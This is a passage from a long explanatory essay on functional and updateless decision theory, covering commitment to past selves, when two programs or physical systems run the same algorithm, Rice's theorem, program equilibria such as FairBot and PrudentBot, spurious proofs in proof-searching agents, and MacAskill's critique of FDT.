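If her policy is to pay on reaching the city, her expected loss is $10,990, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the driver wrongly takes her for a liar. If her policy is to refuse, her expected loss is $990,000. But once CDT and EDT agents have reached the city, they see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

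The agent at the cash machine knows that she is safe, and the agent in the desert did not, so they have different inputs. Policies explain fairly well how they can still be running the same procedure. What she learns on the way determines which entry in the policy applies, but does not change the policy. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* contrasts this with ordinary learning: a Bayesian agent revises its model of the world on new evidence, whereas in UDT the possible worlds stay the same and the selected agents change.

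Philosophers discuss a similar requirement as a condition on plans. Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* formulates it as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if someone could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that she would follow it, and implementable if she could rationally do what it requires at each step. The CDT agent in the desert would gladly settle on paying but will see no reason to pay once she is in the city, so her plan is choosable but not implementable.

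Changes of mind are harder to handle than new information. Ordinary learning changes only *x*, the observations in FDT's equation. In their formal treatment of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent different utility functions depending on whether she has the lesion, so smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she does and −$1 if she doesn't. Since her values enter through *P*, the input that holds her probabilities, they count her as having a different decision function in each case. When she imagines a change in the output of one function, she holds the other fixed.

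By that standard, a gym-goer who comes to dislike exercise a little less has stopped running last week's function. Suppose skipping a visit was worth $1,000 to her last week and is worth $990 today. On this strict view, her choice today no longer determines what she did last week or will do next week, so she should skip the gym. Yet the calculation is almost the same at either figure and favors going. One reader who discussed UDT1.1 accepted the strict view and said that an agent whose utilities change becomes a different agent. This may be the right way to describe a program, but people's tastes shift slightly all the time, so they would have very few past selves unless sameness comes in degrees.

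### The person and the procedure

Soares distinguishes a person from her decision procedure, which can be much smaller. In his example, Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, can tell whether someone will take one box but not what that person will draw on a blank sheet of paper.

Soares compares himself to a long calculation. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, Soares uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and one of the steps is dividing by 7. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation was responsible for the bet. Similarly, Omicron looked at a short procedure that Soares also contains, and Soares thinks the short procedure was responsible for the full box.

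If exact copies of the whole of Soares existed at two times, he would say that both were him and that he controlled the earlier copy's future, including the later copy's past. But he could control only the parts of that past that the later copy had not yet observed, because if the later copy had observed something the earlier one had not, they would no longer be exact copies. On this account, a person's observations limit how far the whole person extends much more than they limit the short procedure.

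The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Soares was addressing, said he would still feel as though he controlled the distant instances. Soares replied with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If he and Carlsmith were playing, both would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. That calculation would govern both of them, but neither would control the other. If they each had to draw something to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would probably differ, because Carlsmith's would depend on details about him that Soares doesn't know.

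Soares thinks people have some say in how much of themselves they include in a decision. They can include the wind on their face and their recent train of thought, or they can reduce the problem to a simple, abstract one. In the numbered rooms, a copy who reduces the problem to "should a copy of me pay?" has left out her door number. To be the only one who refuses, she would need a reason that applies only in her room, number 417. The thought that the others will all pay, so she can save $99 by refusing, is equally available in all thousand rooms. If it persuades her, it should persuade everyone, and then nobody pays.

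This is a better answer than the strict definition of the input, but it depends heavily on how each person simplifies the problem. One copy might reduce hers to "should I pay when my copies are playing?" and another to "should I give away $100?", and they may not then be doing the same calculation. Soares also concedes that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem is using a messy procedure, sensitive to her personality and to whatever arguments she has just heard, so there is little difference between her algorithm and her as a person. The short procedure that appears in many places belongs mainly to people who have already settled on how to decide, so it doesn't help much with a past self who had not.

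### Keeping faith with a past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, July 2026) relies on commitment rather than looking for one computation at two times. It starts from cases in which nearly everyone would like to bind themselves in advance. For example, a blackmailer who predicts people very well will not bother to threaten someone who has already made sure she won't pay. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment wishes, at the cash machine, that she could keep her $1,000, but she pays because her earlier self would have committed her to paying.

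According to Schmied, this gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, even in the Bomb problem, without any claim about changing the past. It also allows that paying may be irrational when the time comes to pay. The agent pays out of loyalty to her past self, which Schmied compares to telling oneself at night to get up early and then doing so. Philosophers have long debated whether a rational agent can be resolute, acting on a plan against her present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that she can, some of which begin by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single actions.

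Loyalty to a former self has an advantage when a person's values have changed, because she can keep a promise to that self even if the two are running different functions. But Schmied's commitment also covers situations the past self never thought about, so the person has to decide which point in time to go back to and imagine what she would have chosen then. In counterfactual mugging, she would commit to paying before the coin toss, since paying is worth $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for refusing, but she would not once she had seen heads. Picking the right past self means deciding what she did not yet know, which is much the same as deciding which observations a policy should cover.

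One reader objected that the proposal gives up too much by conceding that the right choice may be irrational. Schmied does not fully believe in the proposal either, and thinks that ultimately nobody can avoid the metaphysics. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the post, later defends some metaphysical views. Schmied also acknowledges that the commitment does not tell an agent how to treat someone similar but not identical to her, because choosing counterfactuals is a separate matter.

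The payment game shows how much that leaves open. The thousand copies had a single past self this morning, and before the copying she would have committed all of them to paying, whatever the numbers on their doors, for a gain of $900 each. Suppose instead that the players are strangers who happen to run the same program on the same input and have no past self in common. If each supposes that her commitment binds only herself, committing to pay costs her $99, and she has a reason to do it only if she already believes that the strangers' commitments will vary with hers.

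## How one program can recognise another as equivalent

Two agents with the same input can count on giving the same answer only if their programs treat that input alike, and programs can be alike in several ways. Insertion sort and mergesort, for example, both put a list of numbers in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Mergesort merges single numbers into sorted pairs, then pairs into sorted fours, and so on. The two programs return the same output for every list, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

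An exact copy of mergesort has the same text as the original. Adding a comment to the copy changes its text but not the steps the computer takes. Insertion sort differs from mergesort in both text and steps, but it computes the same function because it returns the same output for every input.

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) counts two programs as the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, which are records of the steps in a run. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, says that requiring identical text is too strict, since a few extra spaces would make two programs different, and that requiring only the same function is too loose. For example, a fast method for finding the lowest-weight network that joins a set of points computes the same function as an impractically slow search through every possible network, but few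 programmers would call them the same algorithm.

### The kind of sameness FDT needs

FDT needs the loose kind of equivalence, because subjunctive dependence requires only that two systems compute the same function. Newcomb's predictor may never run the agent's program or follow its steps. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. The two species' programs would presumably have no text in common.

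Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma run programs that are identical except that one ranks the options with insertion sort and the other with mergesort. If two programs must have the same text or take the same steps to count as the same decision procedure, each twin holds the other's choice fixed and defects, and each gets $1,000. If the programs only need to compute the same function, both twins cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. It would be absurd for each twin to lose $999,000 because their programs sort two options differently.

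A matching output on one occasion does not show that two programs are equivalent. A program that cooperates whatever its input gives the same output as an FDT agent in the twins' dilemma. But if the agent supposes that her function returned "defect", she has no reason to suppose that this program would defect too. The two also differ on other inputs. Against someone who is certain to defect, for example, the agent defects and the program still cooperates. Whether they compute the same function therefore depends on which inputs the comparison covers.

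### Why there is no all-purpose "same algorithm"

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 21 and 6, a modern version divides 21 by 6, which leaves a remainder of 3, and then divides 6 by 3, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here.

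Most mathematicians call both the subtraction and division versions Euclid's algorithm. But the division version is faster, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry out only the subtraction version. Blass and colleagues think that whether the two count as the same algorithm depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. A programmer writing software for a phone may care about a difference in memory use that is irrelevant on a large computer. A mathematician who wants to extend the method to polynomials cares mainly about the idea behind it.

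Fixing one person and one purpose does not settle whether two procedures are the same algorithm, because small differences accumulate. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by combining insertion sort with mergesort. With 40 papers, he would make eight piles of five, sort each pile by insertion, then merge the piles in pairs. One pile of 40 would make this pure insertion sort, and 40 piles of one would make it pure mergesort. Slightly changing the pile size hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet a series of such changes leads from insertion sort to mergesort.

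This would be a serious problem for anyone who defined linked choices as those made by the same algorithm. Linked choices always match, so if Ann's choice is linked to Bob's and Bob's to Carol's, then Ann's must be linked to Carol's. Suppose 150 players in the payment game stand in a line, and each runs a program very slightly different from her neighbours'. A player in the middle loses a net $97 by paying if she treats only her two neighbours' choices as linked to hers, but gains a net $50 if she follows the chain to both ends. But somewhere along the line the small differences may have changed what the programs do.

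Sameness of function avoids this, because if two programs agree on every input, and one of them agrees on every input with a third, then all three agree. The point about purposes also seems to favour FDT, whose purpose is to find out which outputs match. A program's speed and memory use usually don't matter for that.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A program cannot always determine whether two others compute the same function. Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, applies to any property of the function a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computing the same function as insertion sort is one example.

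No program can always tell whether two programs compute the same function. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops. We would write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then sorts its input list by mergesort. This new program computes the same function as insertion sort if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. Testing whether it is equivalent to insertion sort would therefore determine whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do for every P.

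Doubrovinski uses the stronger fact that no procedure can list all and only the programs that compute a given function. An agent who needed a complete list of the programs equivalent to hers could not generate it, even with a procedure that ran forever.

Doubrovinski also proposes a measure of how far apart two programs for the same function are. One program is turned into the other through a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must preserve the function of any program it is applied to. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain, minimised over all possible chains. A simple rule can add a comment, but a rule that replaces one method with a very different one must in effect contain evidence that the two agree. He offers a proof that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate this distance even roughly, so the measure may be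 hard to use for judging how closely related two agents are.

Rice's theorem rules out a test for equivalence that works on every pair of programs, but many particular pairs are easy to check. A student of algorithms can prove that insertion sort and mergesort return the same output. If two programs always halt and have only a few possible inputs, running both on every input shows whether they are equivalent. An agent could predict what another program will do on one occasion by running it. But if that program also predicts the agent by running the agent's program, each run starts another inside it and neither program finishes.

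### Programs that read each other's text

The simplest way for one program to recognise another as equivalent is to compare their source code without running either. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

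Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described it before him, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With the payoffs from the twins' dilemma, two players who both submit CliqueBot get $1,000,000 each. If one of them submits anything else instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch.

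A single changed character is enough to prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy of CliqueBot with an extra comment in its code. Both programs defect, which costs each player $999,000. Programmers could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but they would themselves have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

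### Why two differently written programs can cooperate

Instead of comparing programs' texts, Barasz and colleagues search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs can be coded as numbers, PA can prove statements about what programs do.

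Löb's theorem determines what happens when FairBot plays against FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The theorem says that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the implication sounds like something a reliable system should accept for every statement.

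Let FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 be separately written versions of FairBot with different source code. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. PA can read off from the code of FairBot 2 that if A is provable, then B is true. From the code of FairBot 1, it can read off that if B is provable, then A is true.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are each provable, both are true.
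3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't use the fact that the two programs do the same thing, and it works even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also rely on different axioms, even ones that contradict each other, as long as the two sets share a core strong enough for the steps above.

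The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program cooperated unless it found a proof that the other would defect, both would defect and each player would get $1,000, even though this rule sounds more generous. The same six steps prove this, with A and B now standing for the statements that the programs defect.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that they cooperate by Löb's theorem and that neither player can gain by switching to another program. If PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove that a defecting program cooperates, so FairBot will defect against that program.

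Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs up to *k* characters long. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, although it seems that they should fail because each would need a short proof about the result of a search through all short proofs. Duclaux and colleagues have since put this theory into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

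They also study games in which each program gets only partial information about its opponent. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs were allowed to spread.

### Recognizing behaviour instead of identity

FairBot has a weakness, which is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It could have defected and collected another $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Here is what a player earns with each program against various opponents:

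| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| PrudentBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

PrudentBot's extra check needs slightly stronger axioms than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. PrudentBot therefore runs the check in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

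The paper defends taking advantage of CooperateBot, which may seem unkind, on the grounds that almost anything can look like a CooperateBot if one imagines a broad enough range of alternatives. A cold virus "could" have mutated into something worse and didn't, but nobody with a cold feels obliged to repay it by infecting other people.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means that their choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that those opponents behave alike against everyone. This is sameness of function, limited to the cases that PA can prove. Cooperation requires less, since FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other even though they treat CooperateBot differently and so compute different functions. Each has proved that the other will cooperate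 with it.

All this assumes that the programs can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and it may require enormous computations. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical, and have no direct implications for people.

### An agent that searches for consequences

FairBot is a rule built for one game, so it doesn't weigh its options. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev applied the same methods to UDT. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes a version in which the agent is a program A inside a larger program W, which represents the whole world and returns the agent's payoff. A can read its own code and W's. Apart from a safeguard covered later, A looks for a proof, for each action *a*, of a statement of the form "if A returns *a*, then W returns *u*". It then takes the action with the highest *u*.

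In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program W runs the agent program A for both the prediction and the choice. Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove from W's code alone that W returns $1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and $1,000 if A returns "both boxes", so A takes one box.

A comment on Slepnev's post points out that A must find its own copies in W, and that it can do so even when the code is scrambled, provided it can prove the scrambled code equivalent to a clearer version. Suppose the predictor runs a rewritten A that uses insertion sort instead of mergesort. If A can prove that the rewrite returns the same choice, it can prove the same two statements as before and take one box. This is a fairly clean answer to the question of scope: A's output matters wherever A can prove that it matters. But if A finds no proof for one of its actions, Slepnev's procedure makes no recommendation.

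### The $5 and the $10

This kind of agent can fail at a very easy choice. Suppose W returns $5 if A takes a $5 note and $10 if A takes a $10 note. A should take the $10, but *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how A's proofs can lead it to take the $5.

The problem resembles the one with counterpossibles. In A's logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the statement "if A takes the $10, W returns $0" is true if A will not take the $10. Such statements are called spurious counterfactuals because they are true regardless of what the action would bring about.

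Suppose PA could prove that A takes the $5. PA could then also prove that A does not take the $10, and from this it could prove "if A takes the $10, W returns $0". If A's search reaches this proof before the proof that W returns $10 if A takes the $10, A will value the $10 note at $0 and the $5 note at $5, and take the $5. So if PA proves that A takes the $5, then A takes the $5. If enough about the order of A's search is provable in PA, PA can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves that A takes the $5. A finds the spurious proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid, but the same reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate leaves A $5 worse off here.

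*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case where a malicious helper gives a similar agent a valid proof that the $5 is best. An agent could also find such a proof by accident. Suppose W does a long calculation before paying the $10. The genuine proof must include the steps of that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can leave them out. An agent that tries actions with shorter proofs first may then find the spurious one first.

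### Attempts to repair it

Nesov's repair is the safeguard left out above. Before doing anything else, A checks whether PA proves that A will not take some action, and if so, A takes that action immediately. LessWrong writers call this "playing chicken with the universe". A proof that A doesn't take the $10 would make A take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the spurious statement about the $10 can't be derived from one. A then finds the genuine proofs and takes the $10.

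Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, this is essentially the only search strategy that guarantees the best choice. He still finds it unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and nobody knows whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Both his agent and Slepnev's rely on an oracle that can always determine whether a statement is provable, which no real computer has. Limiting the length of proofs would avoid the oracle, but Slepnev objects that nothing in W determines what the limit should be.

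One reader proposed that A should imagine a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is ever impossible. This raises the problem of scope, because the result depends on whether the random choices of A and the predictor's copy of A match. Suppose both are inclined to take both boxes, but each has a 1% chance of picking at random. If they randomise independently, then when A takes one box, there is only a 0.5% chance that the copy did the same and box B is full, so taking one box is worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $6,000. If they always randomise together and pick the same option, taking one box is worth $1,000,000. Someone objected in the thread that the copies would need correlated randomness, which is unrealistic in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

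Other proposals use the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that "if X, then Y" is a genuine counterfactual if its proof is much shorter than any proof that X is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 pays $5, while action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays $10, and otherwise takes action 2. This agent closely resembles modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory in provability logic. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them.

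PA is presumably consistent, so action 1 would pay $10. But if the agent takes action 1, then PA has proved that action 1 pays $10, and PA can also prove, by retracing the agent's steps, that the agent took it. PA therefore proves that the $10 was paid, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is $0, and the agent takes the $5 instead.

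The proof of this spurious statement is short, and PA has no proof that the agent avoids action 1, so Garrabrant's test would accept the statement as genuine. Playing chicken doesn't help either, because it needs a proof that the agent avoids the action.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Too much computing power can also be a handicap. In a case known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than Newcomb's predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but she can reason about it well enough to predict its choice. The agent has the predictor's source code and can run all of it before choosing.

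Suppose a proof-searching agent simulates the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the simulation shows that box B is full, the agent can prove that taking only box B pays $1,000,000 and taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it shows that box B is empty, the agent can prove that taking only box B pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000. Either way, the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this short argument without running the agent, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent whose computer was too slow for the simulation could prove only that the prediction would match its choice, so it would take only box B and get $1,000,000.

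The fast agent has in effect looked into the box by calculating the prediction. A UDT agent gets the million when the boxes are transparent because it doesn't rule out possible worlds based on what it sees. But a proof-searching agent does rule out possibilities based on what it calculates. Once it has worked out the prediction, it treats it as a fixed fact rather than something that depends on its choice.

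The agent could try choosing a policy for responding to the simulation before running it. The policy of taking one box whatever the simulation shows would earn $1,000,000, provided the predictor could foresee it. But choosing a policy also takes calculation, and the agent would need to know which calculations to put off. A commenter on Slepnev's post says there is a good enough account of "fair" problems, where easy proofs link each action to its payoff, but none for even slightly "unfair" ones. The commenter's examples of unfair problems are this case and the prisoner's dilemma between asymmetric players.

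## Whether two physical systems run the same algorithm

The methods for comparing programs all start from source code. A brain, a pocket calculator and a predictor's page of notes have none, so someone must first say which programs they run. Soares and Levinstein assume that there is an answer, since their functional decision theory (FDT) depends on several systems implementing one function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill denies that there is any objective fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. If he is right, an FDT agent could know everything about the physics of her twin's brain and still be unable to tell whether her twin's choice is linked to hers.

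### The foreign calculator

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. For 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336 instead of 7336.

If the "–" sign means what it usually does, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and returns the negative of the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. But perhaps people in that country write "–" in front of positive numbers and nothing in front of negative ones, in which case the calculator is just adding and only the notation is unusual. Both readings fit every answer the calculator will ever give, and MacAskill holds that no deeper fact favours either.

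Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent on a machine with this kind of notation. The agent takes one box if she interprets the machine as having run her algorithm, because she then treats the prediction as depending on her choice, but she takes both if she interprets it as having run a different one. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, so FDT would give no definite advice even when the predictor runs a full simulation. He expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are merely similar, or of when one algorithm's output depends on another's.

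The step from "a different algorithm" to "hold the prediction fixed" is weak. A function that always returns the negative of another is a different function, but anyone who knows what one returns also knows what the other returns. Dai's original proposal already allowed for logically related programs of this kind.

A commenter on MacAskill's post makes a similar point with a simulation that answers in French. If the agent outputs "one box", the simulation outputs "une boîte" and the predictor fills box B. If she outputs "two boxes", it outputs "deux boîtes" and the predictor leaves box B empty. She can compare these outcomes without deciding whether the English and French answers come from the same algorithm. The simulation may also weigh more, use more power and run faster than she does, but these differences don't change what the predictor puts in box B.

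### Part of the US economy

MacAskill also raises a problem with counting any process that matches the agent's under some translation as the same algorithm. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states. One object usually has many such mappings, so it runs many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice.

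In the twins' dilemma, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 to an agent who treats only her twin's choice as linked to her own. Suppose a price index will either rise or fall this month, and a fall would cost her $2,000,000 in savings. Someone maps "fall" to "cooperate" and "rise" to "defect". If she treats the index as another instance of her decision, cooperating is worth −$1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so she defects. If the mapping is reversed, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth −$1,999,000, so she cooperates. Her choice then depends on an arbitrary mapping of an index that has nothing to do with her decision.

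Demski defends FDT against most of MacAskill's objections but agrees with this one. In his comments on the post, he calls this one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account and says that a successful account would not have this consequence.

### Whether a rock can run any program

The worry is older than FDT. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a finite number of states. A few years later, John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time.

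Putnam's argument uses a list to match a program's states to the physical states of an ordinary object. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. A rock is always warming or cooling slightly, so it is in a different physical state each minute: *r*1, *r*2, *r*3, *r*4. If "A" means "*r*1 or *r*3" and "B" means "*r*2 or *r*4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for a longer program with a longer list. If the program is the agent's and its last state is "cooperate", then by this argument the rock has cooperated.

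David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also hold for states the system did not enter. A program determines what would follow from every state and every input. Putnam's list covers only the four moments that occurred, so it does not specify what the rock would have done from a different starting state. A working calculator meets Chalmers's requirement because it would have shown 7337 if someone had keyed in 6288 + 1049.

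But Chalmers found that this condition alone is too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which changes steadily, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state, and the clock's successive readings can stand for the states that follow. The object then implements every automaton that takes no input, even if we count the states it didn't enter. Chalmers therefore added a requirement that hardly any object would meet by accident: separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

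His reply helps FDT avoid counting the economy as running the agent's algorithm. The agent's function takes inputs, so to compute it, a process in the economy would have to give the right answer for every game she might have faced, including games with different payoffs. A price index that happened to fall in the month she cooperated falls far short of this requirement.

The requirement about parts is stricter than FDT needs, though. If one twin ranks her options with insertion sort and the other uses mergesort, their working parts differ, but FDT is supposed to link their choices. Chalmers's reply also doesn't settle how to read the foreign calculator. The calculator would have shown the negative of the usual answer for any input, so it passes his test both as an adding machine and as a machine that adds and then negates.

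Paul Schweizer, another philosopher of computation, accepts that such mappings are easy to find. He regards computational descriptions as conventions that people adopt because they are useful, rather than as facts about the objects. We call a device a calculator because it is useful to treat it as one, and we say it has made a mistake when it departs from our convention. We have no such convention for a rock, so nothing it does counts as a mistake. On this view, Putnam's result is harmless, because we should not expect the bare claim that something computes to explain very much.

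An FDT agent can't be as relaxed about these descriptions, because she acts on them. Choosing by convention what to call the predictor's machine doesn't change how often people who take one box find the million. If Schweizer is right, the links that matter to FDT must come from something other than our calling two processes the same algorithm.

### Demski's two replies

Demski says he would need facts about which computations are taking place even if FDT did not require them. He thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, and that the same computation in another material would matter in the same way. He also needs such facts to reason about which of several instances he might be. He argues that anyone who denies such facts must also give up the computational view of the mind.

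This will persuade only people who think that computation produces minds. Searle rejected that view, so he could have accepted that both FDT and the computational theory of mind fail. The two theories may also depend on different facts. A huge table could list the agent's answer to every possible input. Looking up answers in it would compute the same function as she does, so FDT would link its output to hers. But many who think that computation produces minds would deny that the table suffers, because it doesn't go through the right steps.

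Demski also replies that the links need not be objective. A Bayesian already accepts that the probabilities in a decision problem depend partly on the agent's judgement, and could treat logical counterfactuals the same way. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

How much doubt about the link weakens the case for cooperating depends on the game. Suppose an agent gives probability *p* to her twin's choice matching hers whatever she chooses, and probability 1 − *p* to its being fixed regardless of what she chooses. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if the link is real and loses her $1,000 if it isn't, so she should cooperate whenever *p* is more than one in a thousand. Two people could therefore disagree widely about *p* and still both cooperate.

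In the payment game, they would disagree sooner. If a player's own group of 50 is certainly linked, and she gives probability *p* to all 400 users of her theory being linked, paying changes her expected gain by 350*p* − 50 dollars. Paying lowers her expected gain by $15 if *p* is 10% and raises it by $20 if *p* is 20%.

It is harder to say what would make one of these judgements better than the other. Someone can test whether a coin is fair by tossing it a few hundred times, but nobody can observe a function returning an output that it doesn't return. Demski suggests that experience might still help. If a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, it may find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. He admits that a robot that learned this by ordinary methods would get the answer by accident,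 because nobody designed those methods for logical links.

### Whether one answer helps you find the other

In a 2026 argument about FDT, a LessWrong commenter proposed a more direct test. Two processes count as running the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The calculators pass this test, since anyone who sees −7336 on the foreign one can write down 7336 without doing the sum.

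One objection is that we learn nothing new from the foreign calculator because we can do the sum ourselves. The commenter agrees that the test works only for programs that take enough work to run that a shortcut is noticeable. But an agent needs the test only to find instances of herself, and she doesn't know her own output while she is still deliberating.

The commenter's example is another pair of twins in a prisoner's dilemma. One sits in a red room and runs a program written in the language C. The other sits in a blue room and runs the same program in an invented language, c, which swaps the meanings of capital and small letters. The twin in the red room supposes that her program returns "cooperate" and considers the complete record of that run. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the record still describes a correct run of the program, now for someone in a blue room whose twin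 is in a red one. Translating from C to c never changes what a program does, so her twin cooperates too. The same argument shows that if she defects, her twin defects, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

This also gives the twins with the red and blue badges a reason to link their choices even though their inputs differ, but only if the program treats the two colours alike. If it breaks a tie by choosing the colour that comes first alphabetically, for example, swapping the colours may produce a record that the program would never generate.

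The test covers too much if it is read loosely. In the smoking lesion, learning that she will smoke helps the agent work out whether she has the lesion, but FDT is supposed to hold the lesion fixed. The commenter says that the argument rests on deduction rather than statistical correlation. The agent can deduce her twin's choice from how the programs work, but she can't deduce whether she has the lesion that way.

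Allowing ordinary correlations only with other algorithms wouldn't exclude every version of the lesion problem. In the same year, a critic of FDT pointed out that a program might scan the agent for the lesion and damage her health if it finds one. The program is an algorithm, and her smoking is evidence about its output, so she would still refrain from smoking.

Deduction brings back the risk of spurious proofs. The test also depends on how much the agent already knows. If she has simulated her twin and seen it cooperate, knowing her own output doesn't further help her predict the twin's, so the link between them disappears, as in "agent simulates predictor".

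### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent instead looks for a relabelling, a one-to-one translation between the inputs and outputs of two processes. Let *f* be her decision function, *g* some process elsewhere, and φ the translation. The two are equivalent if

*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

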